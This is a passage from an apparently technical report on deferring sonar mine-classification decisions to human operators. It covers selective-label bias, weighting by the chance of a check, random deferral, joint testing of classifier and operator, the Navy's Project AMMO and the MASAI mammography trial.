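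Réveillard and colleagues therefore also describe a riskier version. It assigns a contact to the nearest class if the distance to that class's hull is at most $\tau$ times the distance to any other hull. If a contact lies 0.2 from the clutter hull and 0.5 from the mine hull, the ratio is 0.4, so the system labels it clutter when $\tau$ is 0.4 or more and requests a label from the operator when $\tau$ is lower. Setting $\tau$ to 0 restores the cautious algorithm. When $\tau$ is 1, the system almost never requests a label once it has an example of each class.

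They tested this version on questions from Quora, sorted into 1,103 groups that each share one answer. It had the lowest regret of the four methods compared, and its lead over the runner-up widened as more questions arrived. However, they report results for the best value of $\tau$ they tried, which a developer would not know in advance, and they have not proved how fast the method's regret grows.

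The assumptions behind the guarantee also fail in mine hunting, because clutter isn't one compact class. If the operator labels a boulder with a 4-metre shadow as clutter, the clutter range in the example then runs from 0.3 to 4 metres and covers many of the mines. The system would dismiss those mines without referring them to the operator. Splitting clutter into boulders, traps and other types would help, provided each type forms its own region.

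A single wrong label has the same effect. If the operator labels a mine with a 1.5-metre shadow as clutter, the system stops referring any shadow between 0.3 and 1.5 metres to the operator, so it never collects the labels that would expose the mistake. A sensible safeguard is to stop automatic decisions wherever the hulls of two classes overlap, since hulls should never overlap if the theory's assumptions hold.

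The guarantee also requires that all cases come independently from one unchanging source. A vehicle that moves from sand to rock violates this condition, and the people who lay the mines may violate it too. Réveillard and colleagues note that if an adversary chooses the cases, every algorithm's regret must grow in proportion to the number of cases. A country that designs its mines to resemble local rocks is close to such an adversary, and the need for labels would then not decline with experience.

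### The US Navy's Project AMMO

Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is the US Navy's attempt to make the whole cycle fast enough for use at sea. It began in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office for commercial technology. According to Verdict (2024), the Navy was concerned that its models were inaccurate and slow to adapt to attacks or changing environments.

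Five companies supplied the software. DIU's *Arize Ai* lists the tasks the software must support, including monitoring a model in use, getting data off the vehicle, retraining, and preparing the new model for the vehicle's hardware, so that the Navy can validate and redeploy it quickly. Arize's component groups similar data so that developers can identify new targets sooner. The component described in DIU's *Fiddler Labs* checks incoming data for drift, which could show the Navy when an update or a new threshold is due.

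During an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. Edwards reports in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers* that the tools cut update time by 97 percent, which would shorten a six-month update to between five and six days. Domino Data Lab, one of the suppliers, reports in *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* that deployment time fell from six months to six days and retraining time from twelve months to six days.

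Bloomberg reported in 2024 that vehicles could receive new models whenever they surfaced, so crews no longer had to take them out of the water for this. Sailors still reviewed images that the vehicles sent. A DIU official said that searching the seabed took half as long as before, and that missions were two days shorter and needed ten fewer sailors.

The Navy has since extended the project beyond mine countermeasures, through an award described in Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). Domino also won the 2026 contract of nearly $100 million. In *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026), a Domino executive claims that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year.

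Faster updates are valuable when an enemy lays a new type of mine. If a navy runs one survey a week and an update takes six months, it will run about 26 surveys with a classifier that has never trained on that type. If the update takes six days, it will run one.

But none of these accounts gives a miss rate or a false-alarm rate before and after an update, so they don't show whether the updates made the ATR more accurate. The savings in time and staff don't show this either, because a search could also become quicker and need fewer sailors if the ATR dismissed more contacts, including mines. Fast updates can also spread mistakes quickly. If an operator labels a new type of mine as clutter, the error could be on every vehicle within a week, possibly before a diver has looked at the object. Training on that label should wait until a diver has checked, even if the update then takes longer than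 six days.

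## Preventing bias when the classifier learns from deferred cases

The operator's labels can bias the classifier even if they are all correct, because they cover only the contacts that the system defers. When the classifier confidently classifies a mine as clutter, nobody labels that mine, so the new training data contains nothing to correct the error. Computer scientists use the term "selective labels" for labels that exist only for cases that a decision rule sent for checking.

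### A label for one contact in ten

A hypothetical system processed 10,000 contacts. It automatically cleared 9,000 as clutter and deferred the other 1,000 to the operator, who labelled them all correctly.

| | Deferred and labelled | Cleared without a label | All contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Mines | 100 | 18 | 118 |
| Share of mines | 10% | 0.2% | 1.18% |

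The developer knows the number of mines only in the first column. One in ten of those labeled contacts is a mine, but the true share among all contacts is about one in 85. The classifier also seems to have missed no mines, because all 100 known mines went to the operator, but it actually missed 18 of 118, or 15 percent.

Medicine has long faced this problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to Begg and Greenes's 1983 work on verification bias, which distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when only selected patients get the definitive examination. Sometimes the missing label can never be obtained. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients after cardiac arrest, for whom a treatment decision can mean that nobody ever learns whether they would have recovered. In mine hunting,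 the label can usually still be obtained, because a cleared contact usually stays on the seabed, where someone can inspect it.

### When the missing labels do harm

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe what a classifier learns from such data. It estimates

$$P(y=\text{mine}\mid x,\,d=1)\quad\text{instead of}\quad P(y=\text{mine}\mid x)$$

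where $x$ is the image and $d=1$ means that the contact got a label. If the system selects contacts by a score that it computes from the image alone, the two are equal for every image that it defers. Once the image is known, the fact of deferral adds nothing.

Suppose the 1,000 deferred contacts are 200 round objects on rough ground, 60 of them mines, and 800 long objects, 40 of them mines. A classifier trained on the labels will learn that the chance of a mine is 30 percent for the round objects and 5 percent for the long ones. If the system defers every contact of these two kinds, both values are right, however many other contacts lack labels. The gap between 10 and 1.18 percent is therefore harmless by itself.

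However, images that the system always clears never get labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a model can only extrapolate to these from labelled images, and may be wrong. If the 18 missed mines are half buried and look unlike any of the deferred contacts, even perfect labels for those contacts will not correct the classifier.

A model that is too simple can also give biased estimates. Suppose the system cleared another 600 round objects, which lay on smooth ground and included 4 mines. A classifier that takes account of the ground still learns that 30 percent of round objects on rough ground are mines. One that considers only shape applies that figure to all round objects, although only 64 of the 800, or 8 percent, are mines.

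If the model has the right form, labels from a narrow band of scores can be enough to fit it. Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025) prove this for medical testing in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*. They assume that each patient's risk follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of measurements, but that the weights are unknown. Their method, SCOUT, tests only patients near the middle of the curve, where sickness and health are about equally likely. It uses the results to estimate the weights, then predicts everyone else's risk from the curve without any random tests. With high probability, the error rate stays below a chosen limit throughout. SCOUT needs more tests than a fully informed system would, but the excess grows only with the square root of the number of patients.

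SCOUT would never test a half-buried mine whose features placed it far out among the clutter, so the guarantee depends on the curve being accurate in that region too. The assumptions also fit mine hunting poorly. They limit the size of the measurements and weights so tightly that no patient's condition can be predicted with more than 73 percent certainty. At an error limit of 5 percent, the method must therefore test at least 81 percent of patients, while the mine-hunting system in the example defers 10 percent of its cases.

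Recalibration can spread the distortion to contacts that nobody labelled. If a developer adjusts all the scores to match the 10 percent share of mines in the labels, every contact's estimated odds of being a mine are multiplied by 9.3. For a cleared contact with an average probability, the estimate rises from 0.2 percent to 1.8 percent. Under the limits in the earlier cost example, that contact would go to the operator, as might thousands of others.

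Testing a new classifier's calibration only on contacts that the old one deferred is also misleading. Suppose the new classifier gives 500 contacts a 5 percent chance of being mines, and 25 of them are mines, so its calibration is perfect. If the old classifier deferred 200 of these contacts, including 20 of the mines, the developer sees a rate of 10 percent and raises scores that were already right.

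The operator's choice of which contacts to check can also depend on information outside the image. For example, 100 contacts might look identical on the sonar, but the operator's chart shows that half lie in a fishing ground, so the operator sends a camera only to the other 50 and finds 9 mines. If the fishing ground contains one mine, the true share of mines among contacts with this image is 10 percent, but the share among the labeled contacts is 18 percent. Adding the chart position to the classifier's input would remove this distortion, provided someone also checks a few contacts in the fishing ground.

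*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for an exact estimate: labelled and unlabelled cases with the same recorded data must be alike, and every kind of case must have a real chance of getting a label. Without such conditions, the data may support only a range. In the example, if nobody checks cleared contacts, the labels are consistent with a true share of mines anywhere from 1 to 91 percent.

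### Why the gap may never close

Collecting more deferred cases does not necessarily help, because each new classifier determines which labels the developer gets next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this problem in decisions such as lending. A model scores applicants, the lender accepts those above a threshold, and only the accepted applicants reveal whether they repay.

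Lykouris and Weng construct a content moderation example in which one kind of post never gets a label. Half of the text posts and 95 percent of the videos are harmful. The software starts with good information about text but none about videos, and reviewers always take a post from the longer queue, after adjusting for how quickly they can review each type. That queue is always the one for text, so with very high probability no reviewer ever looks at a video. The estimated harm from videos stays at zero, so the software leaves them all on the platform.

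The software in this case considers only a review's effect on the post itself, although a label for one video would improve the decision on every later one. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a priority queue, holding at most one post at a time, for posts whose labels would improve the classification. They prefer this to reserving a fixed share of the reviewers' time, which can waste capacity when the number of posts fluctuates.

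A lucky streak can also cause the system to stop collecting labels. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time at some level of confidence, and the system accepts answers without review if it estimates that they are at least 69 percent accurate. The chance that the first three reviewed answers are all right is 22 percent. If they are, a simple average would put the accuracy at 100 percent, and the system would stop requesting the reviews that could lower that estimate.

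This is why Saketos and colleagues start from a pessimistic estimate. For a run of 100,000 questions, their formula estimates accuracy at only about 1 percent after three right answers, and the estimate passes 69 percent only after 38 right answers in a row. But the labels still stop once the system accepts every answer at that level, so it would not detect a later drop in the model's accuracy.

### Operator mistakes stored as truth

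In producing the 1,000 labels, the fallible operator from the earlier cost example would mark 10 mines as clutter and 45 pieces of clutter as mines. If the missed mines are of many types, each type still has mostly correct labels. If all 10 are of one type, the classifier may learn that this type is harmless.

*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies systems in which the same fallible people decide the deferred cases and supply the training labels. For each kind of case, the software assigns a weight to every human expert and to the classifier. The decision is either their weighted vote or the majority vote of a small committee that the software draws according to the weights. The software stores this decision as the true label, then raises the weight of everyone who agreed with it and lowers the weight of those who did not. An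 expert who is right when most others are wrong therefore loses influence.

Suppose three quarters of the experts are always right about type B mines but only guess about type A, while the other quarter do the reverse. If the software starts by choosing experts at random, its decisions are right 87.5 percent of the time for type B and 62.5 percent for type A. Keswani and colleagues prove that training on those decisions does not narrow the gap.

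The proposed remedy is to start with outside information about who is good at what, for example by giving posts in a dialect to moderators who write in it. One algorithm uses this information only to set the starting weights. Another blends it with the learned weights and gradually reduces its share. In one experiment, that share was half after 500 cases and would be a tenth after 4,500.

In an artificial task, each of two simulated experts was perfect on one group of cases and right only 20 percent of the time on the other. Starting weights of 0.6 for the better expert and 0.4 for the worse one were enough for the first algorithm to reach 92 percent accuracy. With equal starting weights, accuracy was 60 percent. The gradual algorithm reached about 75 percent at best.

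The gains were smaller on 25,000 tweets with 40 simulated moderators. When the software had information on only two suitable moderators for each dialect, the algorithms reached 82 and 83 percent, compared with 79 percent for a random committee. Results varied between repetitions by three to six points, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The figures for each dialect are also puzzling because the random committee did better on the dialect that three quarters of its possible members were supposed to be worse at.

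A navy could use its operators' training records in the same way, but this can't produce the right label for a new type of mine that none of the operators recognises.

### The classifier's own decisions as labels

In Keswani and colleagues' design, the classifier votes on the label alongside the humans. Once it has most of the weight for some kind of case and is confident, its own answer becomes the training label, and training reinforces that answer.

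A developer can create the same loop more directly by storing every cleared contact as clutter. In the example, this mislabels 18 mines, which are the ones the classifier needs to learn about. The problem can seem solved because all 10,000 contacts now have labels, only 18 of the 9,000 added labels are wrong, and 1 percent of contacts are labelled as mines, close to the true share of 1.18 percent.

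Suppose 200 contacts look like half-buried boulders, but 20 of them are mines. The system defers 20 of the contacts, including two mines, and clears the other 180, including 18 mines. In the stored labels, 1 percent of the contacts are mines, when the true share is 10 percent. After retraining, the classifier clears such contacts with more confidence and defers fewer of them, so the next survey provides even fewer correct labels.

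The developer can still use the cleared images without treating the decisions as labels. SCOUT, for example, uses patients without test results to estimate how common each combination of measurements is, but never to learn which combinations mean sickness.

### Agreement among experts

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using expert judgment to fill in missing outcomes. They worked with 83,311 reports to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decided which reports to investigate. The data show whether a child was placed outside the home within two years, but only for the reports that staff investigated. The researchers trained a model to predict the staff's decisions. When the predicted chance of an investigation was below 5 percent, they assumed that the staff were right to dismiss the report and added it to the training data as a case without a placement.

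On the real reports, adding these labels barely changed the placement model's overall accuracy, partly because few dismissals were that predictable. The researchers also created artificial outcomes in which the staff's confident dismissals were correct by design. With these outcomes, a model trained only on investigated reports did badly on the dismissed ones, and adding the labels corrected this. The test assumes that staff are right when they are consistent, so it can't show whether they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave the problem of misconceptions shared among staff to later work.

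Mine-hunting operators are likely to share misconceptions because they see the same image and often have the same training. Suppose each of three operators misses 10 percent of mines. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss about 1 mine in 1,000. Now suppose that 5 percent of mines look exactly like boulders, so every operator misses them, and that each operator independently misses about 5 percent of the rest. Each still misses about 10 percent overall, but all three miss about 50 mines in 1,000.

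Consistency from the classifier is even weaker evidence. It clears similar contacts consistently because the same network classifies them all, so accepting those decisions as labels is self-labelling again.

### Weighting by the chance of a check

The direct way to close the gap is to check some cleared contacts at random. The developer then weights each checked contact by one divided by its chance of being checked. If there are $N$ contacts, $\ell_i$ is the classifier's loss on contact $i$ and $\pi_i$ is that contact's chance of a check, the estimated average loss is

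$$\hat L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}\frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}$$

A contact with a 10 percent chance of being checked appears in the sum one time in ten and counts ten times when it does, so its average contribution is the same as if it were always checked.

In the example, the operator labels all the deferred contacts, so each has a weight of 1. Checking a random 10 percent of the cleared contacts adds 900 labels, each with a weight of 10, and should find about two of the 18 missed mines. If it finds two, the weighted total is 100 + 20 = 120 mines in 10,000 contacts, or 1.2 percent. Without weights, the estimate would be 102 mines in 1,900 contacts, or 5.4 percent.

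The correction is right on average but can be far off in a single sample. The 900 checks have a 15 percent chance of finding no mines and a 10 percent chance of finding four or more, which would count as at least 40. When the loss guides training, the classifier can also fit the peculiarities of a few heavily weighted images too closely. The developer can cap the weights, but a cap of 5 would reduce the average estimate of missed mines from 18 to about 9.

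Weights also magnify the false alarms that complicate any audit. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the operator would report about 45 false mines in the 900 checks. At a weight of ten, those false mines count as 450, against 18 real ones, unless someone checks the reports first.

As in a stratified audit, the developer can check some contacts with a higher probability than others, as long as it records each probability and none is zero. Suppose 10 of the missed mines are among the 1,000 cleared contacts closest to the threshold and 8 are among the other 8,000. Checking half of the 1,000 and one in 20 of the 8,000 also takes 900 checks, but it finds an average of 5.4 missed mines instead of 1.8, which gives the classifier three times as many useful examples. The estimated total of missed mines is no more precise, however, because each mine found in the larger group now counts as 20.

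Weighting the labeled cases can't replace the random checks. Each weight is one divided by the case's chance of being checked, and that chance is zero for a contact that the system always clears, so the weight is undefined. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that standard corrections for biased samples fail for this reason when some cases can never get a label.

### How much random deferral is necessary

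A system can make these checks during the mission by occasionally deferring a contact that it would otherwise have decided. Deferring 10 percent of these contacts adds 900 to the operator's 1,000, which takes another two and a half hours at 10 seconds each.

In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) work out how much worse a system must perform when it learns a case's true class only by deferring it. Cases arrive one at a time, and the system starts with a fixed list of rules, each of which either classifies a case or defers it. They compare the system with the rule that defers least among those that make no mistakes over the whole sequence.

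The main algorithm keeps every rule that it hasn't yet found to be wrong. When the remaining rules all give the same answer, the algorithm follows it. When they disagree, it defers with probability $p$ and otherwise picks a class that one of them gave. After a deferral, it uses the label to eliminate every rule that gave the wrong class. A bad rule therefore makes about $1/p$ mistakes before the algorithm eliminates it, which is about 10 if $p$ is 10 percent and 100 if $p$ is 1 percent.

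Over $T$ cases, the guarantee limits mistakes to a multiple of $1/p$ and extra deferrals to roughly $pT$, even if an adversary chooses each case after seeing the system's earlier decisions. When $p$ is chosen to balance the two, both grow like $\sqrt{T}$. More generally, for any $\mu$ between 0 and 1, a system can limit its mistakes to about $T^{\mu}$ with about $T^{1-\mu}$ extra deferrals.

Gangrade and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate. The argument uses two situations that look the same until labels arrive. In one, a certain kind of image is safe to classify, so every deferral of it is unnecessary. In the other, classifying it is sometimes a mistake. If a system makes $K$ unnecessary deferrals on average in the first situation, its average number of mistakes $M$ in the second satisfies

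$$M\;\geq\;\gamma\left(e^{-2\gamma K}\,T-K\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and ½ that determines how much the situations differ. For 10,000 cases and $K=50$, setting $\gamma$ to 0.02 gives at least 26 mistakes. Doubling $K$ to 100 and halving $\gamma$ lowers the minimum to about 12.5. A system that learns only from the cases it defers can't avoid paying in either deferrals or mistakes.

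The upper bounds are less useful for planning. One version of the algorithm has a much better bound when all cases come independently from an unchanging source, but with 600 rules, 10,000 cases and a $p$ of 10 percent, even that bound is 11,500 mistakes, more than the number of cases. The results were more encouraging when Gangrade and colleagues tested that version with 600 rules on CIFAR-10 photographs and gas sensor data. It deferred about as often as the most accurate rule, or less often, and its excess mistakes stayed within the range they expected.

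The theory assumes that every label is right, and one wrong label can eliminate the best rule. If the operator is wrong 12 percent of the time, a perfect rule has a 28 percent chance of surviving ten labels. In the experiments, none of the 600 rules was free of mistakes, so the researchers eliminated a rule only when its observed mistakes exceeded a set allowance. This allowance would also make the method more tolerant of operator error, but they did not prove a guarantee for it.

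They also call purely random deferral somewhat unsatisfying and expect that adapting it to the case would work better. Either way, a mine-hunting system should randomise only the choice to defer. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* describes a method that sometimes picks at random from all available actions, including assigning any of the classes. That would be unacceptable in mine hunting because the system would occasionally label a contact as clutter for no reason. The method also receives feedback on whether each automatic decision was right, which a vehicle searching for mines does not get.

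### Second readings, divers and cameras

Weighting and random deferral change which contacts get labels, but they do not make the labels more accurate. To improve accuracy, a developer can ask a second operator to judge the same images. In the example with the fallible operator, the first operator labels 865 deferred contacts as clutter, including 10 mines. Rereading all 865 takes about two hours and 24 minutes. If the second operator has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, they find nine of the 10 mines and add about 43 false alarms. If five of the 10 mines look exactly like rocks, the second operator finds four or five of the 10.

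The second operator should not see the first label, because it could anchor their judgment. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tests a similar remedy for language models that use past cases to approve or deny requests. A second model decided each past case again from its facts alone, and its answer replaced the stored one. When the stored errors were random, this worked about as well as hiding the stored answers. When the errors were targeted, hiding the answers still left a shift of 16.7 percentage points in the direction of the errors, while deciding the cases again left a shift of between 4.9 and 9.8 points. A second operator may therefore help most when the first operator's mistakes follow a pattern that the second does not share.

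Divers and cameras can settle cases that people can't settle from the sonar image, however many operators look at it. But these labels are also selective, because they exist only for the contacts that divers or cameras visit. If they visit only the contacts that the operator called mines, any mines the operator called clutter will stay mislabeled. They therefore also need to visit a random sample of the contacts called clutter.

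The weights have to account for both steps. If a cleared contact has a 10 percent chance of reaching the operator and then a 20 percent chance of a dive, its overall chance is 2 percent and its result counts 50 times. Contacts too deep for divers have no chance of a dive, so they need a camera inspection or must be left out of the estimate. A diver who finds nothing should not automatically record the contact as clutter, because the recorded position may be wrong or the object may be buried.

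### A test set kept out of training

The verified contacts held back for testing should stay out of training for every later version too, and they must include contacts that the system cleared. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' artificial data, the model trained only on investigated reports looked fine when tested on investigated reports, and its weakness appeared only when the test included the dismissed ones.

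Missed mines are so rare that the 900 random checks find only about two, and the developer has to choose between training on them and setting them aside for testing. Checking at the same rate until the system has processed 100,000 contacts would find about 18 missed mines. Planted exercise mines can fill the test set sooner, but only with types the navy already knows about.

A test set also becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 equally good versions each miss 10 percent of mines, and the test set contains 20 mines. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one version finds all 20 by luck is above 90 percent. Real versions tend to make similar mistakes, so the chance is smaller, but the version with the best score will still usually look better than it is. Developers should compare versions on other verified contacts first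 and use the fixed set only for the one they intend to release.

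## Testing the classifier and operator together

To find out whether deferral helps, the developer has to test the classifier and the operators together, because the result also depends on how well operators judge the contacts they receive. A fixed test set can show only whether a new classifier makes fewer mistakes than the old one.

### Four ways to decide the same contacts

A useful test compares deferral with the alternatives:

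1. The classifier decides every contact.
2. An operator decides every contact without seeing the classifier's output.
3. An operator decides every contact with the classifier's answer on the screen.
4. The classifier decides the contacts it is sure of, and an operator decides the rest.

If the fourth arrangement makes as many errors as the first, the operator's time is wasted. A navy that replaced manual review would give up the second. Kessel calls unaided human performance a natural benchmark for sonar ATR, whether the software helps the operator or replaces them. The third arrangement is easy to forget, but a navy that already owns the classifier can choose it at any time.

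All four have to use the same contacts, because the difficulty of the images can affect the results more than the arrangement does. Eckstein and Irvine (2001), in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, make the general point that a test must separate the effect of the software from everything else that affects the analyst. Clutter is one such factor. Barrett (2008), in *Development of a Human Performance Model as a Baseline for Automatic Change*, observed operators under various sonar conditions, including increasing clutter, to get a baseline for judging software.

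An operator who judged the same contact three times might remember it, so the developer can divide the surveys into three sets and rotate them among three groups of operators. One group judges the first set unaided, the second with the classifier's answers, and only the deferred contacts in the third. The sets switch roles for the other two groups, so operators judge every set in all three ways, but nobody sees a contact twice. If each set has 1,000 contacts and each judgment takes 10 seconds, an operator needs just under six hours, spread over several sessions.

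The classifier's and operator's answers also have to be comparable. A classifier produces a score, while an operator usually says "mine" or "clutter", so a difference in their results may only mean that one has a lower threshold for calling an object a mine. If operators rate their confidence on a short scale, the developer can compare misses at the same false-alarm rate. Turner (1995) also called for common measures for human operators and automatic target recognition, in work on target detection by military aviators.

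### Accuracy on all contacts and on deferred ones

A developer who hasn't tested the classifier and operator together might try to calculate their combined result from separate tests of each. Suppose the classifier from the thousand-contact example is paired with an operator who is right on 95 percent of all contacts but only 75 percent of the deferred ones. The classifier makes 25 errors on the 900 contacts it keeps and would make 45 on the 100 it defers.

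| | Errors on the 900 | Errors on the 100 | Total errors | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 25 | 45 | 70 | none |
| Operator alone | 25 | 25 | 50 | 2 h 47 min |
| Deferral, predicted from the 95% | 25 | 5 | 30 | 17 min |
| Deferral, actual result | 25 | 25 | 50 | 17 min |

The prediction multiplies each accuracy by the share of contacts it applies to, which gives 0.9 × 97.2% + 0.1 × 95% = 97.0%. The true figure is 0.9 × 97.2% + 0.1 × 75% = 95.0%. The developer would expect deferral to make 40 percent fewer errors than the operator alone, when it actually makes just as many. In general, the predicted error rate is too low by

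$$(1-c)\,(h_{\text{deferred}}-h_{\text{all}})$$

where $c$ is coverage and the two values of $h$ are the operator's error rates on deferred contacts and on all contacts. Here that is 0.1 × (25% − 5%), or 2 percentage points.

The table has no row for the aided operator because these figures do not show how often the operator would follow the classifier's answer. In Knocton and colleagues' experiment, for example, students with an ATR were no more accurate than they had been without it.

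Multiplying the two error rates is a worse shortcut because it understates the combined error rate. The classifier is wrong on 7 percent of contacts and the operator on 5 percent, which gives a product of 0.35 percent. That is the chance that both would be wrong about the same contact, and only if their errors were independent. Under deferral, the operator never sees the 25 errors among the 900 contacts it doesn't receive, so even a perfect operator would leave an error rate of 2.5 percent, about seven times as high.

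Multiplying the success rates of two steps gives their combined rate if the second rate is measured on the cases that passed the first step. If a detector marks 80 percent of planted mines as contacts, and the deferral system recognises 88 percent of the mines among those contacts, together they find about 70 percent of the planted mines. A ship's captain needs this combined figure, so the test should cover all the planted mines, including those the detector never marked.

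Because the unaided operators judged every contact, the developer can also look up how they did on the 100 that the classifier would have deferred. Suppose they were right on 75 percent of these, but operators who saw the same contacts as a deferred set were right on only 70 percent. The drop from 95 to 75 percent comes from the difficulty of the contacts. The further drop to 70 percent comes from how the system presents them, such as with a higher share of hard images or a display that anchors the operators' judgment. The developer can try to reduce the second drop, but not the first, by changing the screen.

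### Equal operator time

In the table, deferral matches the unaided operator's result in a tenth of the time. Some of its improvement over the classifier alone might come from adding human labour, regardless of which contacts the operator handles. To measure this, the developer can give the operator 100 contacts chosen at random. On average, the classifier then makes 63 errors on the other 900 and the operator makes 5, for a total of 68. The extra labour therefore accounts for 2 of the 20 errors that deferral removes, and the choice of which contacts to defer accounts for the other 18.

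The comparison depends on how much time the operator has. With nearly three hours per survey, the system could defer more contacts, or a second operator could label the same 100. With only 17 minutes for all 1,000 contacts, an aided operator has about one second for each, which may be worse than not looking at all. The developer should test several amounts of operator time and plot the errors of each arrangement against the minutes used. Unlike a risk-coverage curve, this plot includes the operator's mistakes.

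Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014), in *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, tested the two together using real human operators and data from a mine-search exercise at sea. They measured how recognition performance varied with operator effort under several ways of dividing the work between people and computers. A navy can use such results to choose the division that performs best with its current staff, or the one that needs the fewest staff to perform as well as before. Williams and colleagues say that existing systems without automation could adopt their strategies at minimal cost and risk, with potentially significant gains.

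This is the best design among the naval studies, but its results depend on the recognition software of 2014. A more accurate classifier should leave the operator less to correct, and if its remaining errors are ones that people also make, the best way to divide the work between classifier and operator could be quite different. A navy should therefore use the same method to repeat the measurement with its current software.

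The comparison by Lopera Tellez used both synthetic aperture and sidescan sonar images from exercises, and divided them between operator and computer by the difficulty of the seabed. This kind of seabed rule is a good baseline for a learned deferral score, because the navy doesn't need the learned score if a seabed map drawn up before the mission removes as many errors for the same operator time.

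### Other comparisons in sonar

Most tests cover only part of the four-way comparison. In *Binary classification of mine-like-objects within side scan sonar images using deep learning algorithms*, Chacko and Grabert (2024) compared a neural network with an experienced operator who did the same task by hand. The network classified each image in a fraction of a second but raised more false alarms. Its threshold may explain this, since a stricter one would have reduced the false alarms but probably missed more mines. Because the study used only one operator, the results may also reflect that person's skill rather than the skill of operators in general. The study did not test whether the network and operator would do better together.

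R&D World's *Computer scientists speed up mine detection* describes an experiment that comes closer to testing the classifier and operator together. Software first screened small sonar images, and each person then saw the remaining ones for a fifth of a second while scalp sensors recorded their brain signals. Everyone did better with the screened images than with the full set, and some did better than the software alone.

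Screening changes which images the operator judges. If the software discards 500 empty images and two that show mines, the operator's score on the rest can rise even though the software has missed two mines. A fair comparison counts those two as misses by the combined system. Similarly, when the classifier defers contacts to the operator, the operator's score on them is only part of the combined result.

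### How many mines the test needs

In the original thousand-contact example, 15 of the 100 deferred contacts are mines. The classifier would miss six of them and the operator misses two, but the difference could easily be luck. The operator might find five mines that the classifier missed and miss one that the classifier found. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 22 percent of the time. If three surveys together gave a split of 15 to 3, a split at least that uneven would happen by luck less than 1 percent of the time, provided the results for different mines were independent.

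Deferral and the classifier alone can produce different decisions only on the deferred contacts, so a developer comparing the two can save time by having operators label only those. But these labels give no information about the unaided or aided operator, and the developer can't reuse them when a new classifier defers different contacts.

The operator's miss rate is also very uncertain after one survey. Two misses among 15 mines is a rate of 13 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 40 percent. The upper limit for deferral depends heavily on that rate, as in the earlier cost example, so one survey isn't enough to set it.

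Having more operators judge the same 15 mines improves the estimate for future mines less than the number of judgments suggests. Six operators produce 90 judgments, which are enough to reveal differences between the operators, but all six may miss a mine that looks exactly like a rock. A better estimate requires more mines, of more types, on more kinds of seabed.

A test that plants many mines in a small area can understate the operator's miss rate, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. But if one contact in 85 is a mine, as in the example on selective labels, a test with 50 mines needs 4,250 contacts and takes an unaided operator almost 12 hours. Inserting simulated mines into real images is cheaper, but targets must still be rare and operators must know that they are. A practical compromise is to compare the arrangements on images with many mines, then measure the miss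 rate of the chosen one on a more realistic mixture.

### The MASAI trial in breast screening

Medicine has much stronger evidence about sharing work between people and software, although the best trial did not test deferral. That trial, MASAI, was run in Sweden and is the first completed randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

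In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, software marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it (Lund University, *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*). Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the trial did not test decisions made without a human.

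The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as primary breast cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled screening. The figures below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and the medical reference service epocrates. Values marked "about" were calculated from the published rates.

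| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers detected) | about 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers concluded that AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning that its interval cancer rate was not worse by more than a preset margin. The rate was 12 percent lower, but Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes them as saying the trial was not powered to show superiority. With about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group, the data are compatible with anything from a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more.

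Sensitivity improved more clearly, but the increase is hard to interpret. The AI-supported group had about 76 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists would probably have found some of the other extra cancers at a later screening, and some might never have caused illness, yet all of them raise sensitivity. Mine hunters can avoid this uncertainty by planting targets, because they then know the total number of targets and can keep it the same for every arrangement.

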